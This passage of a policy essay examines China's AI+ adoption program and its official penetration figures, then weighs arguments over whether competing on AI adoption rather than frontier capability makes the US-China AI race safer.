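Managers of state-owned firms may still avoid research that could lose money, because the government evaluates them on whether they preserve and increase the value of state assets. In October 2026, the general offices of the Communist Party and the State Council encouraged state firms to set up research reserves that are exempt from this evaluation, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中辦、國辦：全面實施「人工智能+」行動* (2026). The offices' document also calls for AI+ in every industry, but the reserves could pay for research outside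 AI too.

### Pilot bases

China had set up more than 30 national pilot bases for AI by late 2026. Companies use these bases to test AI tools under realistic conditions before installing them. The operators of each base collect the models, data and compute that an industry needs, and turn successful trials into standards for other firms. In Jinan, for example, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building a base for industrial software and plans 20 demonstration scenarios, Xinhua reported.

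The bases resemble the sandboxes in the American plan, but they address a different obstacle. American drafters were worried about rules and mistrust. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, blamed slow adoption in Chinese manufacturing mainly on cost, the variety of factory settings, and strict requirements for data and reliability, rather than on the limits of large models, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). If he is right, a more capable frontier model would help a Chinese factory less than a cheaper tool already tested on a similar production line.

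### Follow-up in 2026

AI+ is now part of the government's work for its Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). etnet's *【ＡＩ】發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, described five lines of work for the period at a briefing on July 7: China's own advances in models, compute and data; high-value applications; cooperation between AI companies and other firms; international openness; and safety, including faster work on an AI law.

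On October 9, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council ordered the "full implementation" of AI+ in a joint document on "new quality productive forces", President Xi Jinping's term for growth based on new technology. The document calls for AI in traditional industries, more smart devices, and breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, according to National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026).

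Premier Li Qiang reviewed the program with the State Council a week later, on October 16. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), the council concluded that China should use practical applications to drive technological innovation, drawing on its engineering skills and wide range of industries. It also called for new algorithms, more data, better coordination between computing and electricity, and stronger risk assessment.

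Pan Helin, an economist who advises MIIT, supported this approach. He argued that China should first use AI in advanced manufacturing, connected cars and public services, rather than devote itself to competing over the size of large models. Factories would then produce data that developers could use to improve their models (Zhang (2026), in *再提“人工智能+”！国务院最新部署*). In 2017, the State Council had hoped for the same feedback from users to developers. But data from a paint shop mainly helps a model that inspects paint, and may do little for a general model.

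The government is pursuing frontier research as well as applications. UDN's *陸發改委：AI相關行業保持30%以上的高增長* reported that on July 31 the NDRC promised work on the basic theory of large models, more efficient training, and agents, along with more pilot bases. In August, MIIT's vice minister Xin Guobin listed high-performance training chips and world models among the priorities up to 2030, and said that AI funds would invest more (Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026)). The ministry repeated much of this list in early December, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* (2026).

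China's AI computing power has also grown quickly, reaching 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, 177 percent more than a year earlier, according to *陸上半年AI開源大模型全球下載量破100億次 智慧算力年增177％* (Wei, 2026). One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The figure does not separate chips that train models from chips that run them, so it does not show how much of the growth went to frontier scaling.

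CCID, a state research institute, found that Chinese AI systems are for the first time processing more data in inference (running models for users) than in training, according to IThome's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). By June, users were consuming over 175 trillion tokens (short pieces of text or other data) a day, more than 1,000 times as many as in early 2024. The institute concluded that China had moved from developing models to using them on a large scale. The data comparison is weaker evidence about how chips are used, because a model needs more computation to learn from a token than to process one for a user.

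On October 23, the State Council's General Office issued guidelines that could slow AI adoption in some workplaces. They contain 18 tasks for creating jobs with AI and protecting workers it displaces, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Under the guidelines, employers should introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. In labor-intensive industries, officials should manage the scope, pace and intensity of its use, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

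The guidelines also encourage companies that introduce AI on a large scale to create a "buffer period" in which they would warn employees and help them retrain or find other work. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) reports that some projects that could eliminate many jobs would need a risk assessment. A textile company might therefore install its machines more slowly than planned. But the buffer period is voluntary, so a company under pressure to cut costs could ignore it. None of these measures limits the training of frontier models.

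The government still wants rapid adoption. In June, the State Council called for advancing AI+ in its five-year employment plan (Global Times, 2026, *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks*). On November 3, Wang announced that the NDRC would start with difficult or dangerous tasks, such as mining, work at heights and disaster rescue. It would then use the pilot bases to solve problems shared by whole industries, and write detailed plans and a classification of scenarios to support further adoption (Han, 2026, *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案*). Starting with mines fits the employment guidelines, because automation there can prevent deaths as well as reduce the need for labor.

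### How many firms use AI

Chinese officials publish several figures for AI adoption. The NDRC reported in July that AI penetration in "key industries" had passed 80 percent, and Xinhua repeated the figure on December 1. In the same week, an MIIT official told a conference that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers used AI, according to Global Times (2026). The two figures measure different things, so both can be correct.

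| Official figure for 2026 | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| Over 80% | AI penetration in "key industries", with neither term defined |
| Over 50% | People who use generative AI, more than 700 million in all |
| 34.2% | Key scenarios in manufacturing where firms use AI |
| Over 30% | Manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) that use AI |
| 10.6% | Manufacturers of that size that use large models |

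Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) gives the three manufacturing figures together. They suggest that most of the larger manufacturers still did not use AI, and that at most about a third of those using AI used large models. The other AI users may rely on older techniques, such as cameras trained to spot defects.

The NDRC has not explained how it calculated the 80 percent figure. Global Times' *China’s high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation* treats it as a sign of widespread adoption but does not define it either. The agency may count an industry as soon as some of its firms use AI. If there were ten industries with 100 factories each, and 35 factories used AI in each of nine industries but none did in the tenth, that method would give a figure of 90 percent, although only 31.5 percent of the factories used AI.

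China's most advanced smart factories show the same effect. Just over 500 factories have the "excellence" rating, a tiny share of the country's manufacturers, yet they cover more than 80 percent of manufacturing categories, IThome reported. The "key industries" might also include sectors outside manufacturing, such as finance or telecommunications, where firms may use AI more. Nobody outside the NDRC can tell which sectors are included without a definition.

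It is also hard to tell how much of the adoption AI+ has caused. The share of larger manufacturers using AI had already passed 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Chinese state media. The manufacturing plan appeared only in January 2026, so it can't explain that level, although earlier AI+ measures may have contributed. Officials were still reporting "over 30 percent" in December 2026, which is consistent with either rapid growth or almost none.

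The figure for manufacturing scenarios is more precise. Ma and Wang reported that it rose 5.5 percentage points from the previous year. But factories might have adopted much of this AI anyway as tools became cheaper, and the figure leaves out small manufacturers, which probably find AI harder to afford.

None of these figures measures progress toward the 70 percent target for 2027. The closest is shipments of smart devices, including AI phones and computers, which exceeded 100 million in the first half of 2026. To calculate a penetration rate from that, officials would have to decide which devices to include in the total and whether to count older ones still in use.

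## The view that adoption is a better contest than the frontier race

Some scholars and policy writers think a country gains more from using AI widely than from building the most capable model. If they are right, governments could compete over adoption and give developers more time to make frontier models safe. Many of these writers care mainly about growth and national power, so greater safety would be a side effect of their proposals.

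### How technology makes countries powerful

Much of the theory comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Earlier scholars explained the rise of great powers by which country made the major inventions first, according to the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which introduces his book of the same name. In one common version, a country dominates a new industry (a "leading sector"), such as chipmaking, and earns high profits until others catch up.

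Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which almost every industry can use. No country can keep such a technology to itself for long, and most of the gains come from using it in ordinary businesses. The country that spreads it most thoroughly therefore pulls ahead, even if another country invented it.

To spread a general-purpose technology, a country needs what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, universities and training that produce large numbers of people who can adapt the technology to a particular job. A famous laboratory can't connect an AI model to the patient records of a thousand hospitals, because that work takes thousands of competent engineers. On this theory, a government should worry less about its few best researchers and more about whether a mid-sized hospital can hire someone who understands the software.

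Japan is one of Ding's main cases. In the 1980s it led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. If leading in such industries decided which country became most powerful, Japan should have done so. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarizes his argument, Ding thinks the United States stayed ahead because it used computers across more of its economy than Japan did, which raised productivity. The United States had many software engineers and computer scientists who could do this.

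But Japan's rise also stalled because its property and stock bubble burst around 1990 and a long slump followed. American companies led in microprocessors and packaged software, so the United States had not fallen behind at the frontier of computing. The case is therefore good evidence that leading in hardware was not enough for Japan, but weaker evidence that a country can fall behind at the frontier and still come out ahead.

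Applying the theory to AI, Ding told The Wire China that political leaders fixate on the wrong things in the AI race and that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies. His interviewer in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* likewise reports that China does much worse at diffusion than most accounts suggest.

### Why AI takes time to spread

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They distinguish inventing a new AI method from developing products that use it, and both from adoption and diffusion. Each stage has its own delays, so a sudden improvement in models does not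 produce an equally sudden change in hospitals.

One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so it was partly predicting what they already knew. Hospitals that have had this experience are likely to test the next tool for longer.

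Delays also occur where mistakes are less dangerous. The benefits of electricity took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, train workers differently and give them more autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes. Much of an organization's knowledge is also unwritten, so a model cannot learn it by reading, and each firm has to work out for itself how to use AI.

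Proponents of this view would probably say that the rapid growth of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, does not refute them, because opening a chatbot is easy but reorganizing work around it is slow. A study they cite found that in August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and have surely risen, but the gap between trying a tool and depending on it is still a reason to distrust counts of users.

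Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion faces so many obstacles that society will not get the benefits of AI automatically and policymakers have to act. The sandboxes in the American plan and the pilot bases in China both fit this advice, since they could speed up diffusion without requiring a better model.

### The writers who say Washington is in the wrong race

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu, a China analyst, made a similar argument in an August 2025 New York Times essay, excerpted by the blog New Savanna (2025). They complained that Silicon Valley was so taken with artificial general intelligence that it was "bypassing crucial opportunities to use the technology that already exists". They feared that the United States would fall behind China, which they thought cared far less about building AI that surpasses people.

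Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, also urged the United States to move closer to China's approach and turn American inventiveness into "practical applications and evidence-based impact", according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, compared a frontier model to a powerful engine, which is of little use outside a working vehicle. They think models close to the frontier can substantially raise productivity in manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and finance. They make an exception for some military uses, where a few milliseconds may decide the outcome.

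Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars and robots. It warns that American spending on data centers could draw the whole economy into a risky bet on AGI. If AGI arrived late or never, a country that had spent the same money putting existing AI tools into hospitals would still benefit from those tools.

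These writers disagree on who is winning. Klaassen and McDonald cite Ding's book for support, but they think China may be years ahead in deployment, whereas Ding thinks the United States spreads technology better. CSIS found that surveys comparing the two countries contradict each other. The case for competing over adoption doesn't depend on which country is ahead, although writers who want the United States to change its policy have a reason to say it is losing.

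### Why competing over adoption might be safer

A contest over adoption can be positive-sum, meaning that both sides gain. Faster scan reading at a hospital in Shanghai doesn't make patients in Ohio wait longer. American companies also benefit directly from Chinese work. Brookings reported that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap". Some people do lose, such as workers whose employer can't match a more automated foreign factory. But unlike with defeat in a war, a country can usually respond to these losses by adopting the same tools.

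Being second at the frontier may also be only a small disadvantage, because knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, meaning one that uses extra computation to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Competitors also train their models on the outputs of better ones, a practice called distillation. The American developer Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had distilled its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

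Arbel and Tokson conclude that the leader's rapid progress often helps its rivals advance too. They acknowledge that some leads last, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. If frontier AI comes to depend mainly on who has the largest data centers, a lead in it could also last longer than they expect.

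Another part of the safety argument is that customers won't rely on AI they can't trust. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four American developers of self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its license and began shutting down. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla has also been aggressive, and was still facing lawsuits and regulators when they wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these outcomes.

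Four companies are a small sample, and a car crash is easy to see and to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a case where the market failed to reward safety. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms do, and TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely on such algorithms more. A chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people probably resembles social media more than a self-driving car, so its developer may lose few customers by skimping on safety.

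Klaassen and McDonald apply the argument about trust to whole countries. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. To close the gap, they want independent tests of AI systems, open rules for their use and help for displaced workers. They call such safeguards "preconditions" for progress.

Klaassen and McDonald attribute Chinese trust in AI mostly to decades in which new technology visibly improved people's lives, not to careful testing. They also write that weaker protections for privacy and civil liberties made Beijing's rapid adoption possible. Their account suggests that a government can get people to use AI without the safeguards they recommend. Their argument is more convincing for democracies, where people who distrust a hospital's AI can sue, protest or vote against it.

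If these points hold, a state that measures its success by how widely AI is used has less reason to rush the scaling of frontier models. A hospital that needs three years to reorganize its radiology department gains almost nothing if an AI lab finishes its next model in March instead of June. Officials who want the hospital to succeed would do better to use those three months to test the model.

China comes closest to being a real example of a country that puts adoption ahead of the frontier race, since its AI+ initiative sets targets for AI use but none for model capability. Yet Brookings notes that Chinese companies are also rushing to build world-class models, and that the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. It attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to policy and partly to American export controls. This evidence doesn't show how hard China would push at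 the frontier if it had all the chips it wanted.

### If a frontier lead were decisive

The argument would fail if the first country to build a sufficiently capable system gained an advantage that others could never overcome. The most common reason to expect this is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one.

How long a lead lasts depends on how capability grows. Suppose two laboratories improve in the same way, but one started four months earlier. If each adds one unit of capability a month, the leader has 12 units to the follower's 8 after a year, and 48 to 44 after four years, so the lead soon hardly matters. If each doubles its capability every month, the leader stays 16 times as capable for as long as the doubling continues. Nobody can measure capability in such units, so these figures are only illustrative.

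Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth would stay exponential, since technologies usually bring diminishing returns. They expect electricity, hardware and industrial capacity to become the limits, and China has an advantage in some of these. They also argue that a country could secure a lasting win only by using its lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival. Many of China's nuclear weapons systems are not connected to networks, so even a very capable AI might be unable to disarm China.

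Their argument changes when they turn to superintelligence. They accept that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but reply that deploying it before anyone knows how to control it would be "collective suicide with extra steps". That may be true, but it no longer supports the claim that coming second does little harm. A government that expects its rival to deploy superintelligence anyway could agree with them and still hurry.

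Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise. They doubt that AI will be much more capable than people with AI tools, and they expect AI research to be automated gradually. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes these views and their claims that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that progress has strict speed limits.

Although the evidence from electricity and sepsis tools is a good guide to how fast hospitals change, it is a poor guide to how fast frontier models improve. A frontier laboratory can use a new model for its own research on the day training finishes, without asking a hospital committee or a medical regulator. If the model speeds up that research, the laboratory could pull far ahead while most of the economy is still learning to use the previous version.

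In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their prediction about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while their answer to misuse rests on resilience, which means spreading defenses throughout society. They would rather strengthen hospital networks against AI hackers than try to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them. They would probably answer the fear of a decisive lead by saying that a country with strong defenses everywhere is hard to defeat with any single invention. Many of those defenses would use AI too, so adoption has a role in safety. But defenses take time to build, and a government that expects a decisive system within two years may not think it has enough time.

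Schmidt is less dismissive of the frontier. In March 2025 he, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligent AI (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). They proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead. This is compatible with his later call for adoption, but it means he wants restraint at the frontier because it is dangerous, not because it is unimportant. A government that followed only his advice on adoption could end up competing on both adoption and frontier development.

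### If adoption needs better models

The argument is also weaker if better models make adoption worthwhile. A tool that makes a mistake in one scan report out of ten may save a doctor no time, because she has to check every report. If it made a mistake in one out of ten thousand, she might check only the difficult ones. A hospital that has no use for today's model could therefore have good reason to buy next year's, and a state that wanted more adoption would want that model sooner.

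Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT report that 95 percent of AI deployments in the United States had no measurable effect on profit or loss. They read this as a failure to put AI to good use, but the figure alone could equally mean that the models weren't good enough.

The sepsis tool supports their reading. A more powerful model trained on the same hospital records would have found the same misleading clue about antibiotics, and perhaps relied on it more. The remedy was better data and a test in a real hospital. Yang Chao also did not mainly blame the models for slow adoption in Chinese factories. But when an AI agent carries out a task over many steps, small errors build up, and a more capable model could turn a useless tool into a useful one.

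A country can wait a few months for a rival's methods to leak and then adopt a model that is nearly as good, so it does not need to be first. This works well for any one follower, but it relies on someone else continuing to push the frontier. Countries content to follow would add little pressure to the race while still benefiting from it.

### Competing in the language of winning

Most of these writers still talk about national victory. Klaassen and McDonald explain how the West can "win the AI deployment race". Schmidt and Xu warn about falling behind China. Ding writes about the rise and fall of great powers, and power is relative. If adoption decides which country leads the world, a rival's use of AI in its hospitals and factories is a threat. A leader who believed Ding might hurry adoption for the same reason that others hurry frontier scaling.

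They would probably reply that hurrying does less harm here. Diffusion takes decades, so a country loses little by testing a medical tool for another six months, and a failed tool sets adoption back. Klaassen and McDonald say the aim is "to deploy best" and not fastest. The things that help a country win such a contest, like training engineers and earning public trust, are also mostly harmless or good. The language of competition may be partly tactical, since officials in Washington who already believe in a race are more likely to listen to someone who tells them how to win it.

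Narayanan and Kapoor add that a country that adopts AI carelessly mostly hurts itself. They see "no straightforward reason to expect arms races between countries" over adoption, and compare AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because people living near a reactor bore the risk and often opposed its construction. The comparison is good but not entirely reassuring. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident drifted across much of Europe, and a faulty AI agent connected to the internet could cause damage abroad more easily than a reactor could.

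"AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, reported no rush to adopt AI haphazardly and urged people concerned with safety to keep up the pressure to prevent one. The American plan, with its "try-first" culture and its assessments of rivals' adoption, came out three months later. Governments are now more tempted to start a careless rush than they were then, though the plan doesn't prove that one has started.

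The reply is weakest for armed forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis. Paul Scharre, a military analyst, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" over military AI, because AI makes up only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and the harder task is getting an organization to use it well. He expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare, and he worries about automation in the command of nuclear weapons. In military adoption, one army's gain is often another's loss, and a mistake could kill people in both countries. Arbel and Tokson report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commanders who agree with him would feel pressure to adopt AI quickly even without a frontier race.

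## The view that adoption and frontier leadership are one contest

Trump administration officials believe a country doesn't have to choose between using AI widely and building the most capable models, because each helps with the other. In their view, a country that falls behind in one will eventually fall behind in both. If they are right, a government that speeds up adoption also helps its country's frontier developers.

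### What officials count as winning

At the 2025 Senate hearing *AI've Got a Plan*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that America's lead depends as much on other countries adopting its AI as on having the best frontier models. MeriTalk reported that he also said the most important part of the Action Plan was building and exporting the American AI "stack", from chips to applications.

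David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's first AI czar, listed three elements of winning the AI race: out-innovating the competition, building the most AI infrastructure and developing the biggest ecosystem, according to CIO Dive. An ecosystem here means the customers, programmers and suppliers who work with the same products. In a speech in Pittsburgh, Sacks said that if American companies had, say, 80 percent of the world market in five years, "it means we won" (Washington Examiner, *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*).

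Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, likewise said that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He proposed counting the tokens that each country's models process, though this is hard to do for China. Market share also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or revenue. If American and Chinese companies each processed half the world's tokens but the Chinese ones charged 40 percent less per token, the Americans would have 62.5 percent of the revenue.

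Sacks and Krishnan measure success by use. They want the rest of the world to use American products and those products to be the best. Jeffrey Ding also emphasizes use, because he thinks the country that spreads a technology most thoroughly pulls ahead, but he is mainly interested in how well a country uses a technology in its own economy, wherever it was invented.

### The argument in steps

Officials have given the argument in pieces, which fit together like this:

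1. When more people use a country's AI, its developers gain revenue, data and a larger pool of people who know how to work with their products.
2. Developers use these to build better models.
3. Better models attract more users, and the country with the most users sets the standards that others follow.
4. That country becomes richer and militarily stronger, and its rivals find it harder to catch up.

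OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, makes the commercial case for the first two steps by saying that revenue pays for compute. Kratsios has spoken more about data. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he predicts that governments will feed their data into models to provide services, from health records to campsite permits. He thinks it would be "a huge problem" if the models behind those services weren't American.

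However, Kratsios also told foreign governments in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that American security could keep sensitive data within their borders and under their control. If an Indian health ministry keeps its patient records this way, they will improve its own version of an American model but not the developer's next frontier model. Exports would then help frontier scaling mostly through revenue.

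The White House predicts on its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards for AI and "reap broad economic and security benefits." A standard is a shared way of doing things, such as the format in which a program sends a scan to a model. If most hospitals used an American format, makers of medical software would design for it first, and a foreign developer would have to adapt to it.

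But a standard helps its home country less if anyone can use it. Kratsios promised in India that the American ecosystem would be open and interoperable, meaning products from different companies would work together. A hospital could then replace an American model with a Chinese one without changing its other software.

Vice President JD Vance told the radio host Glenn Beck that he worries about AI helping China develop new weapons and aim its missiles far more accurately, according to The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. He compared falling behind to bringing muskets against M-16 rifles. This military concern makes the frontier more important than market share, because an army could use a very capable model that had no commercial customers.

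China's leaders accept the first half of this argument. When the State Council reviewed AI+ in October 2026, it concluded that practical applications should drive technological innovation. China's version of the argument relies less on foreign customers. A steelmaker that needs to control a furnace gives engineers a problem and the data to solve it, even if no foreigner buys the result. The Chinese government also promotes open-source models abroad, which could spread Chinese standards without bringing in much money.

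### When market share and the frontier conflict

The sale of American chips to China shows that adoption and frontier leadership can conflict. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that even older American chips help Chinese developers improve their models. Krishnan countered that the sales take revenue from Chinese chipmakers like Huawei and slow their progress, Axios reported. Both could be right, because a sale could raise America's share of the chip market while shrinking its lead in models.

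An official who calls the two goals one contest still has to decide which matters more in such a case. The administration has tried to divide the chips by quality. Kratsios said in July 2025 that the most advanced ones must stay out of China, and the government was then letting Nvidia sell its less advanced H20 there. Beijing may have seen the same connection between sales and progress, since it told its technology companies that September to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

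### Whether success feeds on itself

The argument assumes increasing returns, meaning that success makes further success easier, and it depends on how strong this effect is. Suppose a developer signs up 100 hospitals, and their money and data improve its next model enough to attract 50 more. Those 50 attract another 25, and so on, until the total levels off at 200. But if the first 100 attracted 120 more, and those attracted 144, the developer would keep growing until it ran out of hospitals. Use improves models in both cases, but an early lead turns into dominance only in the second.

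Sacks himself has described a market that looks more like the first case. In August 2025 he wrote that five major American companies were "vigorously competing on frontier models". He called the situation "Goldilocks" but warned that it could change (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)). If each new customer had given the leader a large advantage, one company should have been pulling away.

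American developers share chip suppliers, cloud companies and engineers, so Sacks could reply that the advantage belongs to the whole country. But that advantage has not kept Chinese developers far behind. In February 2026 Kratsios said that a billion people used the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them abroad. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also placed above another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, in a broader ranking and cost roughly 40 percent less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

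Kimi K3's good results on some tests don't prove that it equaled the best American models at everything. Chinese developers may also have learned from American models. Kratsios hinted at this in India when he said that American companies recognize "the tell-tale signs of American innovation" in rivals' breakthroughs. But if rivals can copy much of what American developers learn from their users, having more users is a smaller advantage than the argument requires.

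### Whether users can leave

Lock-in means that customers stay with a product because switching would cost too much. Kratsios's thinking on exports comes partly from Trump's first term, when he tried to persuade foreign ministers to remove Huawei's telecom equipment. He recalled that they didn't want to buy Western products, even when those seemed better, because the United States had not put together packages that were easy to buy. He wants American AI to reach these countries before Chinese AI does.

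AI models are easier to replace than telecom equipment. A hospital that uses a model over the internet may only have to change some software and repeat its tests, whereas a phone company has to send crews to its towers. Kratsios himself said that technology managers at American companies make suppliers of cloud computing and models compete on price.

Some American companies have already chosen Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, built its customer service agent largely on Alibaba's Qwen. Axios reported that by July 2026 businesses were becoming more interested in open-weight models because of cost, uncertainty about regulation and a desire for more control. The Action Plan encourages such models partly because startups can use them "without being dependent on a closed model provider", according to the text on AGORA. It also states the hope that American open models will become global standards.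 But a company that can switch from an American developer to an American open model can usually switch to a Chinese one too.

Lock-in is probably stronger in other parts of the stack. A government that buys a data center full of American chips won't replace them each time a better model appears. In *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift writes that many governments are hedging against dependence on American AI. Kratsios told his audience in India that the United States was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in" and said of the infrastructure American companies would build, "it's yours." If he keeps that promise, the exports will give the United States less of the lasting advantage that justifies them.

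Weak lock-in could make the capability race faster. A developer whose customers can't leave has less to fear from a rival's better model. If customers such as hospitals can switch within a week, the developer has to keep improving its models to keep them. So the argument could be right that adoption speeds up frontier scaling even if it is wrong about lasting dominance.

### Whether a lead lasts

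Vance thought the United States was probably one to two years ahead of China in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent, and said that in AI "six months is a lifetime". He warned that if China caught up, "we may never, ever have an edge on China in this space again."

Vance therefore thinks an American lead would be easy to lose but very hard to regain. This could be true if China's industrial strength made up for a late start, but he did not give that reason in The Blaze's account. But Kratsios told the Senate that America had a comfortable lead in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. If China could close a gap, the United States might be able to close one later.

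Even a temporary lead can matter, though, because an army that is two years behind when a war starts could lose before it catches up. The military case therefore needs weaker assumptions than the economic one, but it gives the government little reason to hurry AI into hospitals, except as a way to fund developers.

### Why they welcome speed

People who hold this view accept that adoption speeds up work on frontier models and consider the faster pace a benefit. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that "the risk of not being first is high." Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'* quotes the rest of his explanation: "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries." He said being first would help America address those risks.

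Clayton's reasoning works best for dangers that come from a rival. If China had the first model that could break into almost any hospital network, American hospitals might face attacks before they had equally good defenses. The reasoning works less well if the danger is that developers can't control their own models. A laboratory that is six months ahead could use four of those months for extra tests and still finish first. But if the government wants to keep the whole six-month lead, the lead adds no safety, and the dangerous model arrives sooner.

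Clayton says the government can promote safety and development together, as it did with aviation. He rejected a pause in a CNBC interview on September 30, arguing that the United States shouldn't back away while other countries continue and that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). But American regulators have to certify a new airliner design before it carries passengers, while liability law mostly applies after someone has been hurt. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is closer to aviation because it would let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

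The day after Kimi K3 came out, Sacks criticized the push for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, adding that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". But he supports safeguards against specific risks, and Kratsios thinks Americans won't trust AI without rules that protect children and workers. They mainly object to rules that would hold back frontier developers. Clayton's task force is expected to leave most risk management to industry, according to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

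The administration and its critics disagree about whether speed is dangerous and whether a rival would match American restraint. Both answers affect whether slowing down makes sense:

| | China would also slow down | China would not slow down |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed adds little danger** | Both countries wait longer for the benefits | America gives up its lead for little gain |
| **Speed adds great danger** | Both countries gain time to make models safe | America reduces the danger from its own models but not from China's |

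Sacks and Clayton argue as if China would not slow down, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called warnings of existential risk alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. If both claims are right, American restraint would be a mistake. Kimi K3 supports their case in one respect, because American regulators can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model, although speeding up American developers wouldn't stop it either.

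Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, called the claim that China would keep going if America slowed down "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. There has been no direct test of the claim, because the United States has not adopted a policy of slowing its frontier developers. Kratsios has said that the US government "totally" rejects global governance of AI. That leaves the two countries with fewer ways to find out whether each would match the other's restraint, though they could still negotiate directly.

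## The view that national adoption drives speed up the race

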